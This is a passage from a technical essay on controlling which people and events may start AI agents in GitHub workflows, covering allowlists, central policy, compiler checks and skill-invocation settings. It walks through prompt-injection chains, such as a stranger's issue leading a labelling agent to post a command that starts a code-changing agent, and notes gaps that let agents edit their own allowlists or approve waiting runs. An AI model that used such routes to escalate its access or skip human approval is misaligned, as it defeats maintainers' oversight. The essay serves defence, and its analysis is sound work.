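According to Kubernetes' *Documentation*, administrators can list trusted apps by name, and pull requests from those apps skip `/ok-to-test`. Such a list is much narrower than the rule in Anthropic's action that once let any app past the permission check.

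Kubernetes keeps its groups in files too. It decided against GitHub's team feature because the public can't see changes to a team's membership, whereas anyone can read a file's history. When someone edits an OWNERS file, a Prow plugin also checks that everyone listed in it is a collaborator (IBM's *Prow Plugin Catalog*).

The same arrangement could control an agent. It would suit the agent that drafts fixes, because writing one comment takes much less time than reviewing a fix. It would be a poor fit for the labelling agent, because a maintainer who has read an issue and typed `/ok-to-test` could have applied the label in the same time.

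### Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh on GitHub) released *Vouch* in February 2026 in response to a flood of poor contributions. The effort of preparing a contribution used to discourage most unqualified people, but AI tools have removed much of that effort. *Vouch* lets a project require that someone it trusts vouch for a contributor first (mitchellh, 2026). The terminal program Ghostty uses the system, which Hashimoto still calls experimental.

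The list is a text file with one username per line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that person, and maintainers can add a reason. Vouch can check the author of each new issue or pull request and close it if nobody has vouched for them. It can also check a user as a step in any workflow and stop the workflow if the user isn't on the list, so the labelling project could put this step before its fix-drafting agent.

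The usual way to change Vouch's list takes only one person. When a collaborator comments "vouch" on an issue, Vouch adds the issue's author to the file and commits the change. By default, anyone with the triage role or higher can do this, including people who can't write to the repository. The file's history records the change, but no second person has to approve it, so a project that uses Vouch this way doesn't have a reviewed allowlist.

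This trade-off is sensible for Hashimoto's original purpose, because a bad entry mostly wastes some of the maintainers' time. A bad entry is more serious if the list controls an agent that can change code. In that case, maintainers could leave out the comment commands and change the file only through approved pull requests.

Vouch's checks on new issues and pull requests also let bots through. If an agent relied on either check, a stranger might be able to start it through an app, as with the flaw in Anthropic's action. The pull request check runs on `pull_request_target`, which GitHub's new default blocks for public projects, so these projects need a policy that permits the event. Without one, the check never runs, and pull requests from people nobody has vouched for stay open.

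Projects can also choose to trust each other's lists. This spares a known contributor from earning trust again in every project, but it also lets a maintainer of one project admit people to another. rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes combining public lists into a score for each user, with more weight for vouches from popular repositories. rosslazer next planned to let Vouch approve contributors automatically from this data. That might help a busy project sort contributions, but it would be a poor basis for starting an agent, since nobody in the project would have reviewed the person.

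### Source files and lock files

In GitHub's agentic workflows, authors write a Markdown file. The block at the top, called the frontmatter, contains settings such as triggers and permissions, and the body contains the agent's instructions in ordinary language. A compiler turns this file into a lock file, which is the workflow that GitHub Actions runs. GitHub tells authors to commit both files, so a reviewer can compare what the author wrote with what will run.

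If an author opens `roles` to everyone and recompiles, the change appears as one short line in the source and again in the lock file. The lock file also includes the exact version of each action and any settings imported from other files. Reviewers will probably read the source closely and skim the lock file, which is risky because someone could edit the lock file by hand and leave the source unchanged. Recompiling the source and comparing the output with the lock file would reveal the edit.

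The lock file doesn't contain the agent's instructions, which load from the Markdown file when the run starts, so a change to them takes effect without recompiling. Changing "read this issue" to "read this issue and all similar ones", for example, could expose the model to more strangers' text without altering the lock file. Code-owner rules therefore have to cover both files, and maintainers have to turn on required approval, because compiling a workflow doesn't involve a second person.

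Since March, GitHub has also displayed the Markdown source in the summary of each run, according to GitHub's *actions Archives*.

GitHub uses a similar name, workflow lockfiles, for a feature that fixes the versions of the actions a workflow depends on. This feature doesn't affect who may start a workflow. Cloud Posse's *github-actions*, which republishes GitHub's announcements, lists its general release this autumn.

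### GitHub's workflow execution protections

An allowlist in a repository works only if every workflow checks it. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) argued that settings spread across many workflow files are hard to audit and easy to get wrong, and proposed central rules instead. In June it released these rules in public preview as workflow execution protections.

GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes two kinds of rule. Actor rules specify who may trigger workflows, and can name individual users, repository roles, apps, Copilot or Dependabot. Event rules specify which events may trigger them. Administrators can set rules for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. GitHub checks the rules before a run starts, so a refused event never reaches the workflow's own checks. Agentic workflows compile to ordinary workflow files, and GitHub (2026) says existing policy constraints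 apply to them too.

Previously, someone with write access could change a workflow in a commit and have GitHub run the changed version. An allowlist in a file can't prevent this by itself. An actor rule in central policy can let that person contribute code but not run workflows. An administrator can also limit `workflow_dispatch` to maintainers, so that other people with write access can't use it to run an agent from an unreviewed branch.

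Suppose the labelling project permits only its three maintainers as actors, and only `issues`, `issue_comment` and `schedule` as events.

| What happens | Does the run start? | Whose text the agent could read |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | No | Nobody's |
| A contributor with write access dispatches an altered workflow | No | Nobody's |
| A maintainer calls the agent on a stranger's issue | Yes | The maintainer's and the stranger's |
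| The nightly summary starts under a maintainer's name | Presumably, because the recorded actor is permitted | That of everyone with an open issue |

The rules check the actor and the event, but not whose text the agent will read or what the workflow does. If the maintainers let strangers trigger the labelling workflow, the rules would treat an agent that can only choose a label the same as one with shell access. Cline's setup could have passed a policy written to allow issue triage.

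Strict rules can also stop useful work. If the three-maintainer rule covers the whole repository, it stops ordinary tests on strangers' pull requests as well as the labelling agent. GitHub's evaluate mode helps find such problems by letting runs continue and reporting which ones the rules would have blocked. The maintainers could leave it on for a few weeks, but they would have to check rare workflows by hand, since a workflow that runs only at release time might not run in that period.

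The protections were apparently still in preview at the end of November. GitHub had aimed for general release about six months after the March roadmap. A copy of GitHub's *About Actions policies* from late August had the preview notice, and Cloud Posse's feed shows no general release from September to November 30.

GitHub nevertheless uses the same system for the default block on `pull_request_target` that it scheduled for December 2. GitHub says this default does not replace a repository's existing event policy. An administrator who permitted the event in an earlier policy therefore has to remove that permission themselves.

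Central policy also isn't necessarily reviewed. In GitHub's documented setup steps, an administrator creates and saves the rules without a second approval. In a large company, the administrator and the workflow author are usually different people, so the policy still separates their powers. In a project whose three maintainers are all administrators, one of them could loosen both the workflow and the policy. Settings also lack the public file history that led Kubernetes to prefer files to GitHub's teams.

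### Checks that help reviewers

A reviewer can easily miss one line in a long pull request. In February 2026, Anthropic added a check to its action's repository that looks for changes to `allowed_non_write_users`. When it finds one, it posts a comment asking the author to confirm that the setting is necessary. If the workflow already uses the setting, the comment asks the author to check that the change doesn't give Claude new permissions that could create a vulnerability.

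The check posted a comment on the pull request that introduced it, presumably because the new file contained the setting's name. Claude also reviewed that pull request and pointed out that the check searched documentation and source code as well as workflows, which could cause false alarms. People soon stop reading a comment that appears on harmless changes. OctavianGuzu revised the code and merged it the same day.

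The check ran before anyone had merged it, so GitHub must have taken it from the submitted branch. A later pull request could therefore weaken the check and open the setting at the same time. A reviewer could see both changes in the diff but might not get the warning. The comment also doesn't block the merge.

Lint rules, which check a file for known mistakes without running it, can be stricter if a project blocks changes that fail them from being merged. sisaku-security's rule reports a wildcard in `allowed_non_write_users` but accepts any list of names, however long. It lists an OpenAI action as covered, but its documented test checks only Anthropic's setting, so a wildcard in OpenAI's `allow-users` would pass.

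The rule's documentation also recommends `org-members` as a low-risk value. Anthropic's action accepts only usernames or the wildcard, so it would treat `org-members` as a username and wouldn't admit the organisation's members. Anyone who followed this advice would probably notice when their colleagues couldn't start the agent.

A related rule, BoostSecurity's *Default permissions used on risky events*, covers workflows that start from events such as `issue_comment` without declaring their permissions, because they may still get the old read-write default. A Sonar rule warns about privileged workflows that fetch and use code from a fork, so it would not catch a labelling agent that only reads issues. Lint rules take little effort to use and are worth having, but a clean result means only that a workflow doesn't contain the mistakes they check for. A compiler can go further and refuse to build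 certain workflows.

### Habit, stale entries and agents that edit their own lists

The most obvious weakness of a reviewed list is that reviewers may approve changes out of habit. Kubernetes acknowledges a version of this problem in Prow, where an approver's `/lgtm` also counts as an `/approve`, so a single comment can undermine the aim of having two people look at each change. Kubernetes also says that many reviewers get too many notifications to respond quickly. TechRepublic warns owners reviewing workflow runs that GitHub holds as suspicious not to approve unclear cases just to clear the queue.

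A small, separate allowlist is easier to review. If the fix-drafting agent's five names have their own file, changes to that file will be rare and easy to read, and the maintainers can assign their review to people who understand what the agent can do. A trigger setting in the middle of a workflow is more likely to change alongside twenty unrelated lines. Even if reviewers sometimes miss things, a second approval is still worth requiring because an attacker or a careless author then has to get past another person.

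Lists also go out of date. Kubernetes removes reviewers with fewer than ten recorded contributions in a year, and moves inactive approvers to an "emeritus" section where they can no longer approve changes. It calls this a conservative measure, meant to catch only the least active people. Such caution makes sense for reviewers, whose knowledge may still be useful, but a year is a long time to let someone who has left start an agent with write access.

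Stale entries are especially risky when a list uses names instead of account numbers. An expiry date beside each entry would force someone to reconsider it. Vouch's file format has no expiry field, but maintainers could write a date in the space for details.

An agent with write access might also change its own allowlist. A pull request by guzus (2026) let any GitHub user trigger Claude in a small project. The commit named Claude Opus 4.5 as co-author, and Claude's review described the change as minimal and focused. guzus argued that another job would keep the project safe by blocking outsiders who tried to modify workflow files. That job protects the file that controls who can trigger Claude, but it doesn't stop an outsider from putting instructions in the text of a pull request.

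The author plainly wanted the change, so this example doesn't show that Claude was trying to gain access. A prompt injection could produce the same pull request without anyone wanting the change, and a reviewer might trust the request because it came from the project's usual agent. GitHub's agentic workflows give the agent read-only access by default and can send its proposed changes to people for review, but workflow authors can grant direct write access instead.

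Maintainers should keep the agent's account out of CODEOWNERS and require a person to approve any change to the allowlist. They can't assume every approval comes from a person, because GitHub announced this autumn in *Copilot code review* that Copilot can approve pull requests too. Organisation-wide rules give more protection, provided the agent has no credential that can change them.

A project that lets people control an allowlist through comments should also refuse those commands from every account an agent can use. If an agent posts under an account with the triage role, a successful injection might only have to make it write "vouch" on a stranger's issue. Prow could have the same problem if an agent's account belonged to the organisation and could comment `/ok-to-test`.

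## Refusing unsafe paths by construction

A gate in a workflow file, reviewed list or central policy checks each event separately, so it has to be right every time. Some gates fail the same way for everyone, as Anthropic's check did for names ending in "[bot]". Others fail occasionally. If a filter missed one injection in a thousand and attempts were independent, someone who tried a thousand times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

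Structural refusal makes the decision earlier, when an author builds the workflow, or removes the option. If software won't build a workflow that gives a stranger's code access to secrets, no later event can start that workflow. The software can still have bugs, and a bug in a shared compiler would affect every project that uses it. But its developers can look for bugs by testing workflow files, which is easier than predicting everything a stranger might write to a model.

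### What the compiler checks

GitHub's agentic workflows are the main example of this design. GitHub made them generally available for every repository on github.com on October 28, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). Authors can write almost anything in the Markdown source, but only the compiled lock file runs.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler checks that the settings have valid names and types. It allows only certain expressions, which are placeholders that insert values such as an issue's text, and it rejects any that would insert a secret. It also replaces each action's version with an exact commit. Users can add three outside security scanners, including zizmor. If the compiler finds a violation, it stops with an error instead of producing a new lock file.

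A compilation error doesn't disable an existing workflow. If an earlier version compiled, its lock file presumably stays in the repository and GitHub Actions keeps running it.

Strict mode also produces errors, listed in GitHub's *Error Reference*, for a workflow that gives its agent permission to write to the repository, omits its network settings, or permits every internet domain with a wildcard. To let the agent change something, the workflow's author has to declare a safe output, and a separate job makes the change after the agent finishes. GitHub says this prevents even a fully compromised agent from modifying the repository directly. The agent can still request any change the author has declared, which is how the agent in GitLost posted a private file.

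One of the rules has no opt-out. The tool server that gives agents access to GitHub is always read-only, and if authors try to change this, GitHub tells them to remove the setting.

### A workflow that fails to compile

Suppose the labelling project wants an agent to label pull requests, including those from forks. A maintainer chooses `pull_request_target`, which is dangerous because it can combine a stranger's contribution with the project's secrets, and writes this:

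```yaml
---
on:
  pull_request_target:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
network: defaults
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, feature, docs]
    max: 1
---
Choose one label for this pull request:
"${{ needs.activation.outputs.text }}"
```

In strict mode the compiler rejects this file because it doesn't turn off the checkout step. Outside strict mode, the author gets only a warning (as GitHub's *Glossary* explains). The corrected version has one more line:

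```yaml
---
on:
  pull_request_target:
    types: [opened]
checkout: false
permissions:
  contents: read
network: defaults
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, feature, docs]
    max: 1
---
Choose one label for this pull request:
"${{ needs.activation.outputs.text }}"
```

The new line stops the job from copying the repository onto the runner, so there is no code for a later step to run by mistake. The labeller doesn't need the code.

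This rule probably rejects some harmless workflows that would only have fetched trusted code. But the compiler only has to check one setting, without working out which version of the code a job will fetch or whether a later command will run it.

However, the rule doesn't cover every way of getting the fork's code. A step or job that a workflow author adds could fetch it with another command. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that the main protections don't extend to custom jobs or to write permissions that an author grants directly.

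The compiler treats `workflow_run` similarly. If an author doesn't specify branches for the trigger, the compiler gives a warning, or an error in strict mode (GitHub). Adding `branches: [main]` fixes this. The author then has to decide which earlier runs may start the agent, instead of accepting runs on every branch.

### Conditions the compiler adds

The compiler also writes some conditions into the lock file. GitHub Actions evaluates these each time, so they are still gates, but an author can't forget to include them. This prevents the kind of omission that DevVaibhav07 found in three workflows.

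By default, an agentic workflow triggered by `pull_request` runs only if the proposed branch is in the same repository, which excludes pull requests from forks. GitHub's *Fork Support* explains that a workflow's author can allow a particular fork, all forks belonging to one owner, or every fork with a wildcard. The default check compares repository IDs, but these exceptions are written as names, so an exception could admit someone else's fork if the original owner gives up the name.

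Opening this setting may not be enough to run the agent, because a run from a fork on a public repository still can't access a model key stored as a secret.

The compiler also adds a condition that stops agents from running inside a fork. Forking a project copies its workflow files, and the condition skips every job in the copy. GitHub explains that forks lack the secrets and context the agent needs, and that the agent can't run safely with only part of its configuration. The condition mainly prevents accidents, because a fork's owner could remove it from their copy, although the agent would then run without the original project's secrets.

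For `workflow_run`, the compiler adds a condition about the earlier run. GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices* publishes it in full. In symbols, the workflow runs only if

*A* ∧ (¬*W* ∨ (*S* ∧ ¬*F*))

where *A* is the author's own condition, *W* means that the event is `workflow_run`, *S* means that the earlier run belongs to the same repository, and *F* means that this repository is a fork. Because the compiler joins the two parts with "and", the author can make the rule stricter but not looser. Even if *A* is always true, a run from another repository fails.

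The condition still doesn't keep outsiders' text away from the agent. Ordinary tests on a fork's pull request run in the maintainers' repository, so a second workflow that runs after those tests would apparently meet the condition.

Workflow authors can also have the compiler add a lock with the `lock-for-agent` setting. The workflow then locks an issue when it starts and unlocks it afterwards, which GitHub recommends for preventing other changes during the run. This would help with comments that arrive between a maintainer's approval and the agent's reading, but only once the lock is in place, so a comment posted while the run was queued would still be there. The setting doesn't work on pull requests.

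### Platform rules for every workflow

The compiler affects only agentic workflows. A project that runs an agent in an ordinary workflow file, as Cline did, has to rely on rules that GitHub applies to all workflows. The table lists the main ones for public repositories.

| Rule | Who can make an exception | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| A fork's `pull_request` run gets no secrets and a read-only token | Nobody, so an author who needs secrets has to use another event | True refusal |
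| `pull_request_target` takes its workflow file from the default branch | Nobody | True refusal |
| `pull_request_target` can read the default branch's build cache but not write to it | The workflow author | Refusal with an opt-out |
| GitHub's checkout action won't fetch a fork's pull request code in certain privileged runs | The workflow author | Refusal with an opt-out |
| GitHub blocks `pull_request_target` | An administrator | Refusal with an opt-out |
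| A new contributor's run waits for approval | A maintainer, for each run | Gate with a human in it |
| A run that GitHub considers suspicious waits for approval | Someone with write access, for each run | Gate with a human in it |

Of these rules, withholding secrets protects credentials best. GitHub still has to establish that a pull request comes from a fork, but once it does, neither the stranger who opened the request nor the workflow's author can stop GitHub from withholding the secrets.

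By default, the cache rule stops `pull_request_target` runs from saving to the cache. The save fails, and the job continues with a warning. This blocks the kind of step that connected Cline's triage agent to its release job, but GitHub describes the restriction only for `pull_request_target`, and Cline's agent started from new issues. A workflow author can also restore write access with one setting.

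Similarly, the checkout rule doesn't apply to workflows that start from `issue_comment` (GitHub), which many people use to call an agent on a pull request. If such a workflow fetches a fork's code and runs it, only the maintainers' own gates protect them.

### Runs that wait for a person

An organisation can choose among three settings for approving runs from outside contributors. Wiz's *Primer on GitHub Actions Security* notes that an attacker can sometimes bypass this approval by first submitting a trivial correction. Once a maintainer accepts it, the attacker is no longer a newcomer, and later runs may not need approval. A project can prevent this by requiring approval for all outside contributors, though this gives maintainers more work.

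GitHub says it applies these approval policies to prevent people from abusing its computers. The protection of secrets doesn't depend on the maintainer's judgment, so a fork's `pull_request` run has no secrets even if a maintainer approves it carelessly.

In August 2026, GitHub began automatically holding suspicious runs on public repositories. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale* reports that GitHub pauses these runs before they start and requires someone with write access to approve them while signed in. GitHub hasn't published its criteria or said how often it holds harmless runs.

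This system can fail if GitHub doesn't recognise a harmful run or if a maintainer approves one. It is still useful as an additional layer of defence, particularly against stolen accounts, which pass an ordinary permission check. But maintainers can't base their plans on it because they don't know which runs it will hold.

Developers can add a similar step to their agentic workflows. The `manual-approval` setting makes a run wait for approval through one of the repository's environments, where administrators can name the required reviewers. This would be more suitable for an agent that drafts fixes than for one that labels every new issue.

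### Turning the refusals off

In December 2025, GitHub Next documented strict mode as off by default. By July 2026, it was on unless the author wrote `strict: false` (GitHub). An author who got an error could therefore turn it into a warning by adding that line.

Opting out of strict mode may no longer work on public repositories. GitHub lists an error for workflows that run on a public repository without having been compiled in strict mode, and the only fix listed is to recompile. If that error stops the run, as its wording suggests, the labelling project couldn't opt out. A company could still opt out on a private repository, where agents may also read text from outsiders, such as forwarded customer complaints.

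The `roles` setting is easier to loosen. The role check runs each time before the agent starts, not during compilation, and setting `roles` to `all` removes it. None of the strict-mode errors GitHub lists concerns this setting, so a workflow that lets anyone start its agent can apparently compile without an error.

The corrected labeller above passes strict mode but, like GitHub's starter triage agent, it needs a looser `roles` setting before it will respond to strangers. On a public repository, an administrator would also have to permit `pull_request_target`. The maintainers would then rely on the other restrictions, mainly that the agent has read-only access and can request only one of three labels.

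The compiler can determine which event starts the workflow and what the agent may request, but not whether a particular issue is a bug report or an attack.

### What a compiler can't check

The compiler would accept two workflows with identical settings even if one told the agent to choose a label based on an issue's subject and the other told it to carry out any request in the issue. GitHub acknowledges that this layer controls which components a workflow loads and how they connect, but doesn't constrain what happens during a run.

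Before the agent reads the event's text, GitHub disables mentions of other users, converts HTML tags to a harmless form, removes web addresses outside the permitted domains, and truncates very long text. These steps block several tricks that depend on formatting, but they don't remove instructions written in ordinary English, so the label "Safe for AI consumption" in GitHub's diagram of the process is too strong.

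After the agent finishes, a second model examines its proposed changes for leaked secrets, malicious code and other problems. If it finds any, the workflow stops before making the changes. This check is useful, but it can occasionally miss something. The fixed list of labels is more dependable because no person or model has to recognise an attack.

### Refused work can move elsewhere

An author whose agentic workflow doesn't compile can instead write a standard workflow that runs a coding agent's command-line program directly. This workflow can use the same model and trigger without going through the compiler. @IT's *GitHub、IssueやPull Requestの処理を自動化する「GitHub Agentic Workflows」テクニカルプレビュー公開* (2026) compares the two approaches and describes the agentic version as having stricter constraints and clearer points for review.

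Suppose a maintainer wants an agent to run a contributor's tests with access to a private package registry. The compiler rejects the first attempt, so the maintainer copies an example that uses a different action, gives it a broad token, and has it working the same afternoon. The project is now less safe than if the compiler had allowed a limited version of the job. How often this happens is hard to know, but Cline's triage workflow shows that a few lines in an ordinary file can create a serious risk.

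A good error message can reduce the temptation to bypass a restriction. When strict mode rejects a write permission, GitHub tells the author to use a safe output, which often serves the same purpose. Central policy can also cover the ordinary workflows that the compiler never processes.

### Exceptions that reviewers can see

Defenders of opt-outs can reply that some projects need them, and that an exception written in the file is at least visible to reviewers. GitHub named its checkout opt-out `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` for this reason. A reviewer can also search a whole organisation's files for `strict: false`, `roles: all` or a wildcard in `forks`, which is much easier than searching for a condition that somebody forgot to write.

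Visibility helps only if someone reads the line and understands it. Cline's wildcard was visible in its workflow file for weeks. A short setting such as `roles: all` may look routine to a reviewer who doesn't know that the agent will read strangers' text.

According to GitHub's *Frontmatter*, an author who wants to suppress a threat-detection rule has to name the rule and give a reason, and may add an expiry date, after which the rule applies again. The compiler rejects an exception without a reason. It can't check whether the reason is good, but a reviewer can.

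GitHub could require the same for `roles: all`. The labelling project's maintainers would then have to write that strangers may start the agent because it only chooses labels. If someone later gave the agent a shell, a reviewer could see that the reason no longer applied.

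## What a running agent may start

A running model can trigger another workflow by posting a comment, or deploy the project by running a command. If what it starts has more authority than the model does, limiting the model's own permissions won't contain a successful prompt injection.

Suppose the labelling agent is allowed to add labels and post comments. The project's second agent, which drafts bug fixes and can change code, starts when someone with write access posts a comment beginning with "/fix". A stranger can't give that command directly, but can write an issue containing a prompt injection that makes the labelling agent post it. If the labelling agent's account passes the write-access check, the agent that can change code starts work on the stranger's issue.

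This chain is an illustration, not a recorded attack, though the two workflows that RyotaK combined had a similar weakness.

### Events that start no new runs

GitHub blocks the simplest version of this chain. According to GitHub, events that a workflow causes with its own job token don't start new workflow runs, apart from a few exceptions. The labelling agent's comment would appear on the issue but wouldn't start the workflow that waits for "/fix".

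The protection depends on which token the workflow uses. GitHub's documentation has two nearly identical workflows that add the label "triage" to each new issue. One uses the job token, and the label starts nothing. The other uses a personal access token, which acts for the person who created it, and the label starts every workflow that listens for labels. A GitHub app's token has the same effect. In the labelling project, the results would be:

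| Token used to post the comment | Recorded actor | What the fix-drafting workflow does |
|---|---|---|
| The job's own token | GitHub's automation account | Doesn't start |
| A maintainer's personal access token | The maintainer | Starts, and the check for write access passes |
| A GitHub app's token | The app's bot account | Starts, but the gate refuses the bot unless someone has listed it |

The personal token is the most dangerous option, because a gate that checks only the account treats the agent's comment as the maintainer's. GitHub recommends using a personal token or an app's token when one workflow is supposed to trigger another. But any event the job causes with that token can then trigger a workflow, including events the workflow's author never meant to use as triggers.

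The two dispatch events are exceptions to the rule and always start runs, even when sent with the job token. According to RunsOn, a company that sells runners for GitHub Actions, the token needs write access to Actions for `workflow_dispatch` and to the repository's contents for `repository_dispatch`. A labelling job needs neither permission, so its maintainers can leave both out.

GitHub added another exception in June 2026. When a workflow uses its job token to open, update or reopen a pull request, the resulting `pull_request` runs now wait for approval from someone with write access. Previously they didn't run at all, so people could accidentally merge untested changes (GitHub, *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*, 2026). Other activity on the pull request, such as adding a label or closing it, still doesn't start any runs. Using a personal or app token instead also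 avoids the approval step. The documentation for the self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server 3.20 lists only the two dispatch exceptions (GitHub).

GitHub describes the general rule as a way to prevent accidental loops, but its gaps matter more for security than for loops. The rule applies only to workflow runs, so an agent service outside GitHub Actions may still react to the comment. It also doesn't stop `workflow_run`, which needs no token.

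The labelling agent's comment also stays on the issue, where the fix-drafting agent may read it if a maintainer later calls that agent there. A filter that allows everything from the labelling agent's account would let the comment through, even though a stranger's text shaped it. Maintainers should therefore trust anything an agent writes after reading strangers' text as little as they trust the original text.

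### Lists of workflows an agent may start

Some projects want one agent to start another. A triage agent might pass a likely bug to a workflow that tries to reproduce it. GitHub's agentic workflows support this with a safe output called `dispatch-workflow`, which lists the permitted targets:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  dispatch-workflow:
    workflows: [reproduce-bug]
    max: 1
```

According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the compiler confirms that each listed workflow exists in the repository, accepts `workflow_dispatch`, and isn't the workflow that contains the list. During the run, the agent can start only the listed workflows. If a listed workflow is in another repository, the compiler can't check its file, and the author has to list the permitted repositories.

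The default limit is one dispatch per run, and an author can raise it to 50. A summary table on the same page gives the default as 3, so setting the number explicitly is safest. The limit matters most when the workflows an agent starts can start others. If every run may start *k* more, the *d*th step of the chain can have *k*ᵈ runs. With a limit of 1, each step has a single run, but with a limit of 50, the second step could have 2,500. GitHub enforces a five-second gap between dispatches, which would spread 50 dispatches over only about four minutes.

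Even a limit of 1 may not end a chain of workflows. The compiler rejects a workflow that lists itself, but the documented checks don't include one for two workflows that list each other.

A target list controls which workflows an agent can start, but the agent also supplies the workflow's inputs. If the workflow inserts a free-text input into another model's prompt, text written by a stranger can reach that model through the agent. An input limited to a few fixed options can carry much less information from the stranger.

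A dispatch can also hide who began the chain, because GitHub replaces the original actor. In the labelling project, the actor for the reproduction workflow would no longer be the stranger who opened the issue. A related output, `call-workflow`, runs the target inside the original run and keeps the actor, so it is the better choice if the target's own gate checks the actor.

An agent can name only the default branch unless the author permits others. But if neither the agent nor the author names a branch, a run that started from a pull request uses the pull request's branch, so the permitted workflow could run in a version that nobody has reviewed. An author can prevent this by fixing the branch with `target-ref`.

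For more sensitive targets, the author can require a person's approval. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* shows how to tie `dispatch-workflow` to an environment with named reviewers. GitHub says its own infrastructure enforces the wait for approval, so the agent can't influence it through the workflow's logic.

Agents can bypass some approval steps. In July, GitHub (2026) introduced a feature that can hold changes to issues for review when an agent is less confident about them. GitHub calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of suggesting it. The approvals would help the labelling project catch doubtful labels, but they wouldn't stop a misled agent from applying a label that triggers something else.

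Several other safe outputs can start an agent. `assign-to-agent` assigns an issue to Copilot, and `create-agent-session` opens a new Copilot session, once per run by default and up to ten times. An author can also have `create-issue` assign each new issue to Copilot, so an agent that may file issues can also start another agent. If an author declares no outputs, the agent can still create one issue unless the author sets `create-issue` to false.

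The riskiest of these outputs may be `approve-workflow-run`, which lets an agent approve a run that is waiting for permission. A project that enables it keeps the approval step, but a person no longer makes the decision.

### Approval of runs on Copilot's changes

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called the Copilot coding agent, can trigger workflows by pushing code. It pushes to a branch in the project's own repository, so the rule that withholds secrets from forks doesn't apply. GitHub instead makes the workflows wait until someone with write access approves them.

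As of August 2026, Copilot coding agent's GitHub Actions workflows still need a person's approval by default, but administrators can let them run immediately by turning off the "Require approval for workflow runs" setting. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced this option in March because waiting for approval slows down testing. GitHub warns that turning the setting off may let unreviewed code from Copilot gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

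Fast tests help an agent fix its own mistakes, so a project could reasonably skip approval if its tests use a read-only token and no secrets. If the same event also starts a job with publishing credentials, the approval is worth the delay.

GitHub tells reviewers to look especially carefully at changes to workflow files before approving. Reviewers should also read changes to tests and build scripts, because an ordinary workflow runs those too.

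The approval doesn't cover everything Copilot can start. GitHub's automations run the cloud agent on a schedule or in response to events, and GitHub acknowledges that an issue or pull request from one automation could trigger another. Workflows on the resulting pull request still need a person's approval, but by then the second agent has started and read its input.

By default, automations ignore events from people without write access. But GitHub attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation. If that person has write access, the pull request would presumably pass the next automation's check, even if a stranger's text influenced its contents. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics API adds agent app activity* links to an announcement that comments can now start automations.

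Two other restrictions limit the damage. The automation's author chooses which tools it may use, and the person GitHub credits with a pull request can't approve their own pull request. The second restriction applies to merging, so it doesn't prevent a chain of agents from posting comments or using other tools.

### Commands that only people may start

The same problem exists inside a single agent, because many agents come with stored commands. In Claude Code, these are called skills, and each one is a file of instructions for a task. A person can start a skill called "deploy" by typing `/deploy`. By default, both the person and the model can start any skill.

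A skill's author can allow only people to start it by adding `disable-model-invocation: true` to the settings at the top of its file. Anthropic recommends this for tasks with side effects, such as deploying code or sending a Slack message. Claude Code then removes the skill from the model's context. If the model tries to start the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to perform the same steps another way. Anthropic says to expect Claude to suggest that the person run the command.

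The opposite setting is `user-invocable: false`, which stops people from starting a skill but still lets the model start it. It suits background information, such as notes on how an old system works. A skill author who confused the two settings could create a deploy command that only the model can start.

Claude Code blocks the skill call whether or not the model cooperates, but it relies on the model to follow the instruction not to find another way. If the model has a shell and the deployment credentials, it can still run the underlying script. The setting therefore protects well against a model that deploys too early because the code looks finished, but much less well against prompt injection.

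The setting is also easy to disable by accident. Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so the model can still start the skill if the setting's name is misspelled. If Claude Code can't parse the settings, it loads the skill without any of them. Under default deny, both mistakes would block access rather than grant it. Maintainers can add a separate permission rule that denies the model that skill, but, like the setting, this rule leaves the shell open to the model.

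A person's message can also let Claude run a command that it is otherwise barred from starting. Typing `/deploy` at the start of the message runs the skill, while typing it after ordinary text gives Claude permission to run it. This could be a problem in a workflow that pastes an issue into the prompt, because the message would then include a stranger's text. It is unclear whether Claude Code would treat a command name in that text as permission, so maintainers should keep deployment skills out of such workflows.

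Starting a skill can expand an agent's permissions. A skill's `allowed-tools` field lets the model use the listed tools without asking for approval during the turn in which the skill starts. If the model can start a skill that pre-approves shell commands, it can run them without the approval prompt that would otherwise have stopped it. Anthropic advises people to review this field in any repository before running Claude Code there, because the field takes effect even in a folder they have not marked as trusted.

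OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes a similar setting for Codex, `allow_implicit_invocation`, which is true by default. If a skill's author sets it to false, Codex no longer selects the skill automatically when a request matches it, but a person can still call the skill by typing a dollar sign and its name. OpenAI doesn't describe any restriction on reaching the same result through a shell, so the setting is best understood as a control on automatic selection.

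Codex and Claude Code both use an open format for skills, but Anthropic describes the control over who can start a skill as Claude Code's extension to that format. Codex keeps its own setting for this in a separate file. A project that uses both agents therefore has to configure each one separately to prevent it from starting the deploy command on its own.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services, similarly distinguishes a service's prompts, which are prepared instructions meant for a user to choose, from its tools, which are functions meant for the model to call. Claude Code follows this distinction by showing MCP prompts as commands a person can type.

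A prompt is only text, however, and the tools carry out the work. If a hosting service offers both a "deploy" prompt and a deploy tool, the model can still deploy by calling the tool even when the prompt is reserved for people. To prevent this, the service would have to leave out the tool, or the application would have to require a person's approval for each call.

None of these settings removes the path if the model can reach the same credentials another way. The reliable approach is to keep the deployment credentials off the agent's machine and put them in a workflow that waits for a reviewer. The agent's token should also lack permission to dispatch that workflow.

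Limiting what an agent may start is harder on a maintainer's own computer, where an agent with a shell may be able to use the maintainer's logins and start the deployment workflow under their name. Requiring a second maintainer's approval would catch this, as long as the agent can't use that maintainer's login too.

### Four actions in the labelling project

The three maintainers could divide the work as shown in the table, assuming the agent runs in a GitHub agentic workflow with no shell access to anyone's personal credentials.

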